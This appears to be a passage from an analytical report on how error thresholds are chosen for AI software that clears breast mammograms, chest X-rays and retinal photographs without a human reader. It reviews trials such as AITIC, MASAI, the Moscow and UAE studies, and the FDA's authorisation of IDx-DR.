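A high cut-off could offset some of the missed cancers by catching others. If the programme had sent the highest-scoring 1% of examinations to a consensus meeting, 147 of the interval cancers would have been among them. But radiologists had already taken 51 of those to consensus and failed to diagnose them, in some cases after recalling the woman, which leaves 96. To offset the 21 cancers lost at the 50% setting, radiologists at the meetings would have had to recognise about a fifth of the 96. At the 70% setting, recognising all 96 would not have offset the loss.

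Hovda and colleagues could clear exactly 70% because they already had every score. A working programme has to fix the cut-off before it screens anyone, so its automation rate will differ from the planned rate, as PRAIM's did.

### Leaving low scores unread

AITIC, a trial in the Spanish city of Córdoba, comes closest to testing this in practice. It enrolled 31,301 women and compared two strategies for each. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI strategy, Transpara cleared mammograms it scored 7 or below, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers chose this design because they expected the AI strategy to cut the workload by more than half without worse detection or recall, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*.

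Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about six more false alarms for each extra cancer found, a low ratio by Dutch or American standards. Both increases came from women who had ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. The rates stayed about the same for women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

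Every woman also had ordinary double reading, so no patient depended on the software alone. This made the trial safe to run and showed which cancers radiologists would have caught among the images the software scored low. But the trial could not test how radiologists would behave, or how women would feel about screening, if nobody looked at most of the images. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the researchers want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme leaves most images to the software.

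Another programme could not safely copy Córdoba's cut-off of 7, because the same score evidently covers a different share of women depending on the population and the type of image. Three studies used version 1.7 of Transpara to clear low-scoring exams. A cut-off of 7 removed 64% of the reading in Córdoba, a cut-off of 5 removed 63% in Lauritzen's Danish data, and a cut-off of 3 removed 49% in a Swedish simulation with tomosynthesis. Each programme therefore has to check its own score distribution before it chooses a cut-off.

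The extra recalls also use up some of the time saved. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, allow one minute for reading a mammogram and an hour of radiologist time for each recall. At those rates, AITIC's AI strategy saved about 40,000 minutes of reading and added about 13,000 minutes of recall work. For women with two-dimensional mammograms, the added recalls would cancel more than 60% of the saving.

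Reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of breast radiologists' working time in Norway, so halving it would free 4.5%. A rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel that saving. A programme that judges its cut-off only by the number of readings saved could therefore increase radiologists' overall workload.

### The British trial

In November 2026, England's health service invited the first women to a much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the trial aims to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years, and a specialist will still see every scan.

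The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three groups, assigned by clinic day. The first has ordinary double reading. In the second, the software replaces the second reader. In the third, the software's score determines whether one or two people read the mammogram, and a very high score always sends it to arbitration. Each centre will use one approved AI system, chosen at random, which should help separate the effect of the workflow from that of a particular product.

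EDITH states its tolerances in absolute numbers. The researchers consider detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women a meaningful gain and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They agreed the recall limit with representatives of patients and the public.

EDITH's limit on recalls is surprisingly strict. A system that only just met both the recall limit and the detection target would cause one false alarm for each extra cancer it found, while the Dutch programme implicitly accepts at least 18. The patients whom Boone and colleagues surveyed about bowel scans accepted thousands. AITIC's AI strategy would fail EDITH's test because it led to seven extra recalls per 1,000 women, even though it found one more cancer per 1,000. A limit on recalls protects healthy women and clinic time, but when it is separate from the detection target, it can rule out extra recalls that many women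 would accept in exchange for finding more cancers.

### Overdiagnosis, single products and deaths

Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have harmed the woman, who may then have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. This is called overdiagnosis. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers over the next two years. Some of the other 65 would have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm.

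The PRAIM results are more concerning. Of the extra cancers detected (one per 1,000 women), 60% were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to a milk duct and may never spread. Detection of invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, an increase that could be due to chance.

A position paper by an expert panel, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, replies that most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. This is only partly convincing, since a slow-growing tumour that would never have caused harm could also fit that description. A better reply is that MASAI's gain in sensitivity did not extend to in-situ cancers. The next screening round will be more informative, because correspondingly fewer cancers in the AI group would mean that the software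 had been finding them early.

Overdiagnosis also affects the choice of cut-off. If a third of the extra cancers found by a lower cut-off are harmless, 20 false alarms per extra cancer is equivalent to 30 per harmful cancer. That ratio doesn't include the harm of treating the harmless cancers.

Another objection is that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine, in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM partly address this, since they used different software and also found no loss of detection, and PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers. But these studies tested different workflows, so they do not confirm MASAI's particular cut-off. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, pools MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD with a Korean study but advises against using the pooled result, because the three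 studies addressed different questions.

Scores can also change between versions of the same product. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 1.7 of one system gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in Norway, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. In a scheme like MASAI's, that would change how many cancers go to two radiologists, so a programme may need to recalibrate after such an update.

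None of these studies has shown that AI-supported screening prevents deaths, which is the purpose of screening. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi et al., 2025) therefore treat the software as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule. They also call for strict monitoring wherever a programme adopts it.

A trial that compared deaths would have to follow a very large number of women for many years, and by then the software would be obsolete. PRAIM's software went through ten updates in under two years. Interval cancers are a reasonable substitute in the meantime, because they are often more advanced or aggressive than cancers found at screening. MASAI's AI group had fewer large interval cancers than the control group (38 against 48) and fewer of the aggressive types (43 against 59), but neither difference is big enough to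 rule out chance.

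## How are thresholds set when a machine clears chest X-rays alone?

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). In autonomous reporting, software sends a report of "normal" straight to the doctor who requested the X-ray, without a radiologist looking at the image. Radiologists read the other X-rays. One product, ChestLink, has a European CE mark for this use, but British law still requires a person to sign every report.

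Breast-screening software looks for one disease, but a chest X-ray can show pneumonia, a tumour, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and a single cut-off has to cover them all. Commercial programs usually score each abnormality separately, so researchers who want one number per film often take the highest score.

They then place the cut-off so that the software clears very few abnormal films. As in breast screening, a false alarm only means that a person has to read the film, but if the software wrongly clears a film, the doctor may stop looking for the cause of a patient's cough. Reading a normal chest X-ray is also quick, so each cleared film saves little time, and under the cost rule a small saving justifies only a small risk.

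### The price of very high sensitivity

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial program on the chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the films abnormal. The program flagged 1,090 of those, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 films with critical findings. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal films, or 28%, so radiologists would still have had to read more than 90% of all the films.

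The hospitals' routine reports had identified only 72.3% of the abnormal films and 93.5% of the critical ones. Compared with those rates, the cut-off looks stricter than necessary. Plesner's group examined this question in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) by testing three settings on films from 1,961 Danish patients, 1,231 of whom had "remarkable" films. The numbers of missed films and the last two columns below are calculated from the percentages the group published.

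| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films cleared | Automation rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 | about 1 | 9% | 1 in 180 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 | about 12 | 18% | 1 in 30 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 | about 25 | 21% | 1 in 16 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% doubles the automation rate. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about 54 more films, and nearly one in four of those is abnormal, so a hospital seems to have little reason to go that far.

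The researchers also set the software to the same sensitivity as the routine reports, 87.2%, so the software and the reports each missed 158 remarkable films. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or the reports. The radiologist graded a miss as "critical" if the finding would have led them to phone the referring doctor, check that someone had acted on it, or ask for more imaging.

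| Grade of missed finding | Software | Routine reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

When the software missed as many films as the radiologists' reports did, it made nearly twice as many critical misses. Plesner says in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that this is because radiologists interpret a film in light of the patient's situation and the software does not. To make no more critical misses than the reports, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%, which means missing about 57 remarkable films instead of 158. This finding supports a strict cut-off better than a general wish for caution does, although it depends on one radiologist's grading of old films.

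Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, compared two cut-offs on 1,670 films from two Dutch hospitals. One was the manufacturer's default, which was designed to find abnormalities. They set the other, more conservative one so that the software would hold back 95% of films with any abnormality.

| Films the software cleared | Conservative cut-off | Default cut-off |
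|---|---|---|
| All | 314 (19%) | 753 (45%) |
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| With a clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| With a clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| With an urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| With a critical finding | 0 | 0 |

The default setting would have cleared another 439 films, including 24 with urgent findings, or one in 18. Neither setting missed a critical finding, but the sample contained only 19, enough to establish with 95% confidence only that sensitivity is at least about 85%. Schalekamp and colleagues found that the conservative setting would have removed 15% of the workload when they included the bedside, children's and incomplete films that the software did not assess in the total. The saving in time would be smaller, because normal films are the quickest to read.

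### Why one cleared film in 13 was abnormal

In the 2023 Danish study, 10 of the 130 X-rays the software cleared were abnormal, a false omission rate of 7.7%, even though its sensitivity was 99.1%. In a study of about a million X-rays from India, software with a sensitivity of only 66.7% had a false omission rate of 0.1%.

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a rapid review of 11 studies, gives both sets of counts. The rates below are recalculated from those counts for six of the studies.

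| Setting | Films abnormal | Sensitivity | Automation rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 1 in 13 |
| Singapore hospital | 61% | 97.6% | 29% | 1 in 20 |
| English hospitals and general practices | 50% | 99.4% | 39% | 1 in 130 |
| South Korean health checks | 11% | 97.2% | 43% | 1 in 140 |
| UAE visa screening | 1.5% | 96.2% | 71.5% | 1 in 1,250 |
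| Indian general population | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 1,000 |

Most of the difference in false omission rate between Denmark and India comes from prevalence. The Danish hospitals had between two and three abnormal films for every normal one, while the Indian sample had one abnormal film for every 333 normal ones. If the two programs swapped countries but kept their sensitivity and specificity, the Danish one would have a false omission rate of about 1 in 10,000 in India, and the Indian one would have a rate of 46% in Denmark. Clearing every Indian film unread would have produced a rate of only 1 in 334, so the software's rate of 1 in 1,000 is a modest improvement, and it missed a third of the abnormal films.

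The rates depend on the software as well as on prevalence. The English and South Korean rates are almost equal, although half the English films were abnormal and only a ninth of the Korean ones were. The English software missed a smaller share of abnormal films and cleared far more of the normal ones.

The position of the cut-off also matters. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, tested the program qXR on 522 chest X-rays from general practices and outpatient clinics in England, 12% of them abnormal. It cleared 348, of which two were abnormal. One showed a nodule that proved to be cancer, and a later CT scan of the other patient was normal.

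Lowering qXR's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.15 would have eliminated both misses and sent about 110 more films to radiologists. Kumar and colleagues identified this cut-off after seeing the results. It would have cleared about 238 films without a miss, which is only enough to support a miss rate below 1.3%. Five of the study's seven authors worked for Qure.ai, which makes the software.

Some of the review's other figures need correcting. Vasilev and colleagues list the Danish share "autonomously sorted" as 28%, but that is the share of normal films sorted this way. Their own counts give 8.5% of all films. For the Dutch study they list 53%, which is also the share of normal films cleared at the conservative cut-off. Schalekamp's figures for all films are 19% and 45%. Part of the confusion may come from the word "sensitivity", which the Dutch researchers mostly used for the share of normal films that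 the software recognised.

The review's "weighted" average automation rate of 42.3% is actually the unweighted average of the rows in its table. Weighting by the number of films gives about 77%, because three very large studies dominate. Neither figure would help a hospital predict its own rate.

The Indian figures may also be wrong, though the point about prevalence would still hold. The review calculates most of its counts from published percentages, and the 66.7% sensitivity it gives conflicts with the figure of over 95% that *Autonomous AI for Multi-Pathology Detection in Chest X-Rays* (Subramanian and Jaikumar, 2025) reports for the same system.

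### Moscow's "100% sensitivity"

The largest test of autonomous sorting in working clinics took place in Moscow between May and September 2024. Three commercial programs processed 575,549 films from preventive check-ups and sorted 54.8% of them as normal. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) report clinically significant errors in 0.05% of cases.

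That 0.05% is a share of all the films, including those the software passed to radiologists. Among the 315,491 cleared films, experts found 411 misses and classed 290 as clinically significant. The false omission rate is 1 in 1,088 for clinically significant findings and 1 in 768 for all findings. The fictional breast-screening board would have to decide whether its limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to all misses or only to clinically significant ones.

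The review, whose authors include several of the Moscow researchers, reports 99.9% sensitivity and 100% specificity for the programme. It counts all 260,058 flagged films, 45% of the total, as truly abnormal, with no false positives. *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs*, by Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues, reports that 16.7% of chest X-rays were abnormal. If that share applied here, the sensitivity for significant findings would be about 99.7%. In an earlier Moscow sample with a narrower list of target findings, the abnormal share was 0.8%, which would put the sensitivity near 93%. The false omission rate is more trustworthy because it doesn't depend on how many flagged films were truly abnormal.

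The Moscow team wanted cut-offs that missed no abnormal films. *A New Model of Organizing Mass Screening Based on Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence* (Vasilev, Tyrov and colleagues, 2023) describes how they had chosen one in earlier work. In a set of 88,048 films, a cut-off of 34, chosen with Youden's J, missed 64 of 670 abnormal films. The team then took 1,000 of the films that highly rated radiologists had read and looked for the highest cut-off that missed no abnormal film. That cut-off was 49, and it cleared 758 of the 979 normal films.

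Only 21 of those 1,000 films were abnormal, so catching all 21 supports only a sensitivity of at least 87%. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval from 100% to 100% because they calculated it by repeatedly resampling the same films. Since the original set had no misses, none of the resampled sets could have any.

A more basic problem is that, unless the researchers rescaled the scores, the "maximum sensitivity" setting would have missed at least the same 64 films in the full sample. The program's score is its estimate of the probability of disease, so a cut-off of 49 clears more films than a cut-off of 34. Some of the 64 may have been normal films that less reliable radiologists had mislabelled, but 21 abnormal films are too few to establish that all of them were.

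For the 2024 programme, the researchers again say all three programs were set to 100% sensitivity, with the same impossible confidence interval, so the 411 misses were predictable.

### Reducing the misses without moving the cut-off

One remedy is to have a second program check every film that the first one clears. In *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results*, Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) passed each of the 411 missed films to a different program. The second reading caught 130 of them, including 74 of the 290 significant ones. One program caught all 130, from the 358 films it received, while another received 53 films and caught none.

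The researchers expect a second program to reduce the number of cleared films by up to 15% to 20%. With a reduction of that size, radiologists would have to read about 47,000 to 63,000 more films, or roughly 640 to 850 for each significant miss avoided.

Restricting who may enter the scheme looks much more effective. In *Errors in automated triage of preventive chest scans* (2025), Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy traced the patients' records and found that 188 of the 290 significant misses were infiltrates or consolidation, the cloudy areas typical of pneumonia. Of those 188 patients, 161 already had symptoms of an acute respiratory illness and abnormal lung sounds. They should have had a diagnostic X-ray, which a radiologist would have read, instead of a preventive one.

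Excluding those 161 patients would have reduced the significant misses to 129, or about 1 in 2,400 cleared films, without changing the software or the cut-off. The rule works like a car's operational design domain. It would also cost very little if clinics ask about symptoms and act on the answers.

### Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE study, the largest in the review, covers 1,309,443 films of visa applicants. qXR would have cleared 936,252 of them (71.5%), including 749 that radiologists had called abnormal. That rate of 1 abnormal film per 1,250 cleared is good even for a healthy population, since clearing every film would have produced a rate of 1 in 67.

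But the study measured agreement with radiologists, as the software maker's summary, *Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Ray Classification at Visa Screening Centers in UAE* (2024), shows. A film that both the radiologist and the software wrongly called normal therefore counts as a success. The full paper, AlJasmi, Ghonim and colleagues' *Post-deployment performance of a deep learning algorithm*, has ten authors, half of whom worked for Qure.ai.

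The Danish results suggest how much this could matter. Routine reports there missed 28% of the films that three specialists judged abnormal. If the visa radiologists had missed the same share, and the software had cleared half of the films they missed, the false omission rate would be about 1 in 210, six times the measured rate. Visa radiologists have a narrower task, focused on tuberculosis, and probably missed fewer findings that mattered for it. Still, even a sample of a million films does not correct for errors that the radiologists and the software share.

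In their review, Vasilev and colleagues rate the UAE study at high risk of bias because migrants in visa centres differ from the general population. They also rate the certainty of the overall evidence as low, partly because studies used different and sometimes unclear reference standards. This low rating is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the technology is ready for clinical use.

### What counts as "normal"?

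Nash and colleagues point out that radiologists have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. A film that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might be worrying in a healthy 25-year-old. After an operation, a radiologist has to distinguish expected changes from dangerous ones. And a normal film doesn't rule out disease, so a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still need a CT scan.

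The definition of "normal" can change the error rate more than the choice of cut-off. At the Dutch default setting, 311 of the 753 cleared films (41%) had some abnormality, though most of these were harmless, such as a pacemaker or a calcified artery. If films with only clinically irrelevant findings count as normal, the false omission rate (the share of cleared films that were not normal) falls from 41% to 14% at the default setting and from 19% to 5% at the conservative setting. If only urgent and critical findings count as abnormal, the rate is 3.7% at the default setting and 1.3% at the conservative setting.

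Experts also disagree about which findings are harmless. The Moscow researchers classed an enlarged heart and healed fractures as clinically insignificant, while the Dutch radiologists classed an enlarged heart and old rib fractures as clinically relevant. An enlarged heart was the most common abnormality in the Moscow study of how often abnormalities occur, so reclassifying it could change the published error rate a great deal.

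Nash and colleagues want the profession or its regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals use these systems, and manufacturers to disclose the one they used. That would make products comparable, but one definition may not suit every clinic. A practical alternative is to set a separate tolerance for each grade of finding, much as Lin and colleagues let users limit the errors in each diagnosis.

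Counting all misses equally lets a hospital use a single number, but it hides differences in severity. In the Danish comparison, the software and the routine reports each missed 158 films, but the software's misses were more serious. If a critical miss counts as ten significant ones and an insignificant miss as nothing, the software did about 75% more harm than the routine reports.

Separate tolerances, such as one for critical misses, require more evidence. By the rule of three, a hospital that tolerates one critical miss per 10,000 cleared films needs about 30,000 cleared films with no critical misses. At the Danish setting with 99.0% sensitivity, it would have to collect about 165,000 films to get 30,000 cleared ones, and a specialist would have to check each cleared film.

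A stricter cut-off will not reliably catch a disease that the software does not score. One of the four urgent findings that the software missed at the conservative setting in the Dutch study was a CT-confirmed mass at the root of the lung. The software scored ten abnormalities, and Schalekamp and colleagues suspect that it could not detect this mass.

### Tuberculosis, where a flag leads to a laboratory test

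Many tuberculosis (TB) screening programmes work in places with few radiologists, and software reads the chest X-rays to decide who gets a laboratory test, usually on a sample of sputum. A false positive therefore uses up a test, and after a false negative, someone who may infect others goes home without one.

The World Health Organization asks for a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 70% from a triage test for tuberculosis (TB), which selects people for a more accurate laboratory test. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, and the laboratory test makes no mistakes. A triage test that just meets the target would flag 90 people with TB and 2,970 without it. The programme would run 3,060 laboratory tests instead of 10,000 and miss 10 cases, or 1 in 694 of the people it cleared.

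A sensitivity of 90% would be unacceptable for reporting hospital films as normal, but it is easier to defend in TB screening, where the realistic alternative is often to test far fewer people. The target applies only to TB, so a programme should not report a film with a low score as normal, because the film could still show cancer or heart disease.

WHO advises programmes to choose their cut-offs locally because the same score can mean different things in different products, versions and populations, as it can in breast screening. For example, scars from past TB can look like active disease, so a cut-off that works among young adults may flag too many people in a population where many have had TB.

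To calibrate the software, a programme scores the X-rays of a local sample and gives everyone in it the laboratory test, even people with low scores. The programme can then work out how many tests each cut-off would require and how many cases it would find. Here is a fictional result for 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Tests per case found |
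|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 60% | 4,055 | 95 | 43 |
| 50 | 90% | 70% | 3,060 | 90 | 34 |
| 60 | 80% | 85% | 1,565 | 80 | 20 |

A programme with 3,100 tests can use a cut-off of 50 and meet the WHO target, but one with only 1,600 has to use 60 and miss it. With another 1,500 tests, the smaller programme could find 10 more cases, using about 150 tests for each extra case compared with an average of 34.

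A programme could skip the laboratory tests during calibration and pick the score that flags as many people as it can afford to test. It would stay within its budget but would not know how many cases it was missing. Measuring sensitivity is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 90%, the software must flag all 29 of 29 cases, and finding that many cases at this prevalence means testing about 2,900 people. Software with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass less than a quarter of the time, so most programmes would need a larger sample.

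Khaleej Times' *UAE: AI outperforms human radiologists, records zero false negatives* reports a claim from Abu Dhabi that a model called AIRIS-TB had no false negatives in more than a million visa-screening X-rays and could automate up to 80% of routine assessments. If one in 1,000 of those X-rays showed TB, there were about 1,000 TB cases, and catching all of them would support a sensitivity of at least 99.7%, provided the checks on the cleared X-rays were reliable.

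Some users need a cut-off for quality control. In *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of X-rays from immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, the researchers considered both Youden's J and cut-offs that made the predicted number of abnormal films match the true number. They expected their models to help with quality control at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Matching the total makes sense for monitoring how often clinics report abnormalities, but it would be a poor way to choose whom to test, because a false alarm in one person cancels out a missed case in another in the total.

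The same number of laboratory tests also finds fewer cases where TB is rare. If only 20 people in 10,000 have the disease, the cut-off of 60 still leads to about 1,500 laboratory tests, but they find 16 cases instead of 80.

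## What must be shown before a machine may read medical images alone?

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy without a doctor looking at the images. This damage to the retina, at the back of the eye, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. The FDA had never before allowed diagnostic software in any field of medicine to work without a doctor interpreting the images.

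IDx-DR works in ordinary primary care clinics. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software gives one of three answers: the patient has more than mild retinopathy, the patient does not, or the photographs are too poor to judge. The clinic refers patients in the first group to an eye specialist and advises those in the second to repeat the test later.

### The performance floors for IDx-DR

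*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The software's maker paid for the trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and expert readers graded those to establish the correct diagnosis. The maker locked the software and its cut-off before the trial, and an outside firm kept the company away from the software and the results until the end.

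The company had discussed two performance floors with the FDA in advance.

| | Floor | Result | 95% confidence interval | Value in the statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 77.5% |

The software flagged 173 of the 198 patients with retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from those calculated directly from these counts because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases, then adjusted the percentages for this.

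Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded both floors. Its estimated sensitivity was above the 85% floor, but the confidence interval extended below it. Their statistical test used lower thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The software could have missed about twelve more patients and still passed that test, although missing five more would have brought its estimated sensitivity below 85%. If the true sensitivity was 87.4%, showing with the usual confidence that it was above 85% would have taken about 1,700 patients with retinopathy instead of 198.

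In its decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA says only that the floors reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". Expected enrollment therefore helped determine the standard. The FDA compared benefits and risks in words, without assigning relative weights to missed cases and needless referrals.

### Why one miss in 23 was acceptable

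Of the 581 patients the software cleared, 25 had retinopathy, or 1 in 23. The fictional breast-screening board, with its limit of 1 in 1,000, would have rejected that error rate. The FDA gave several reasons for accepting it. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later test offers another chance to find it. Patients with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway, so some of those whose disease the software missed will get a proper examination. For the same reason, a false alarm only sends a patient to an appointment they should have had.

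The first two reasons are weaker than they look. In a separate study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. Photographing an unchanged eye again would probably repeat the mistake, so a later test helps mainly if the disease has become easier to see. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of yearly appointments, which is the reason for putting the software in primary care.

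A better case compares the software with what would happen without it. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 patients have retinopathy, about the same share as in the trial. If half of those 240 see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, the highest figure that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, 88 patients learn that they have the disease. Software used on all 1,000 would detect about 210 of the 240. The gain would be smaller if patients ignored the referral, or if a negative result persuaded people to skip a specialist they would otherwise have seen.

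The missed cases were also mostly mild. The software caught 37 of the 38 cases in which the photographs showed a threat to the patient's sight. When the researchers also counted cases of swelling that showed up only on a retinal scan, it caught 47 of 51.

An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to better reference images, which revealed disease that the photographs given to the software could not show, and partly to the novice photographers. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss about 6 of the 198 patients instead of 25.

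### Ungradable images are deferrals

Among the 852 patients with a usable reference grading, the software gave a result for 819, or 96.1%. It rejected the photographs of the other 33 as too poor. The FDA's summary counts 38 rejected patients, which would lower the share to 95.6%. Rejecting an image is a form of deferral, but it is based on picture quality rather than uncertainty about the disease.

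IDx-DR has a second cut-off, for image quality. A separate algorithm checks focus, colour, exposure and field of view before the diagnostic software runs. If the photographs fail, the operator retakes them up to three times. If they still fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more attempts. About 65% of patients needed only one round of photographs, and 24% needed the drops.

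Ten of the 33 patients who got no result had retinopathy, so safety depends heavily on what happens to this group. The FDA requires clinics to immediately retest or refer anyone who gets no result. If clinics refer all 33, the sensitivity of the whole procedure is 88.0%, and its specificity falls to 86.3% because 23 of them did not have retinopathy. If clinics treated "no result" as a negative result, sensitivity would be 83.2%, below the floor.

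Deferral also affects some groups more than others. The researchers could not analyse the results of 73 patients, because of either the software or the reference images. Of these, 48% had a clouded or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of the other patients. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but 47% of the 73 were Black, compared with 28% of the others, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

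### The conditions attached

The FDA authorised IDx-DR through a route called De Novo, which is for devices unlike anything on the market. This created a new category with "special controls", which are conditions that later products in the category must also meet. The maker must:

- document the software on the basis of a hazard analysis, covering its algorithms, the cameras it needs, cybersecurity and how it handles failures;
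- measure sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are right, under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and show how results vary between operators and cameras;
- provide training in how to take usable images;
- test whether the training works;
- write a protocol that defines which changes to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness;
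- label the product with its trial results and with warnings, including that it screens for one disease only and that patients still need follow-up care.

The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and one model of camera.

The special controls set no minimum sensitivity, so later products have had different floors. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists floors of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity for the program of that name, a rival to IDx-DR that the FDA cleared in 2022. Among 1,000 patients of whom 240 have retinopathy, a product that only just met those floors would miss 7 more cases and refer 34 fewer healthy people than one that only just met IDx-DR's. Which is better depends on whether a missed case is worse than about five needless referrals, and the FDA accepted both. AEYE-DS exceeded its floors, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity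 of 91%.

AEYE-DS went through the more common 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new version of IDx-DR took the same route in the same year. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the maker tested that version on data from the original trial. Reusing the data avoids a second trial, but a test set becomes less independent each time a developer uses it.

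### Software that prioritises, assists or decides

Most radiology software in the United States has a more limited role, and the evidence the FDA wants depends on that role.

| Role of the software | Who reads the image | What a miss leads to | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises urgent scans | A radiologist reads every image | The scan waits its normal turn | Accuracy, and faster review of urgent scans |
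| Assists by marking or scoring findings | A radiologist reads every image | The radiologist may still notice the finding | Doctors read better with the software than without it |
| Decides alone | Nobody, unless the software flags or rejects the image | The patient goes home | Accuracy of the software itself, with its intended operators and equipment |

Under the federal rule, software that prioritises scans may not remove any from the reading queue. AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* quotes a similar limit for software that marks suspicious areas, which is not meant to replace a radiologist's review or to be used for triage. Even if a company's detection software is excellent, the company therefore can't tell hospitals to stop reading the images the software leaves unmarked, because that would be a new intended use, which needs its own evidence.

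Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that on 1 April 2026 the FDA declined to relax its reviews even for software that works alongside a radiologist. Harrison.ai, which makes such software, had petitioned the agency to exempt four types from the 510(k) process under certain conditions. The FDA had found that over several years it put every application in one product category on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants had obtained authorisations before.

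The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse, since they look at the same images. The FDA disagreed, because a doctor often doesn't know the right answer at the time. A radiologist who sees a suspicious mark on a mammogram may need a biopsy to find out whether it is a false alarm. The objection is stronger for images that nobody looks at.

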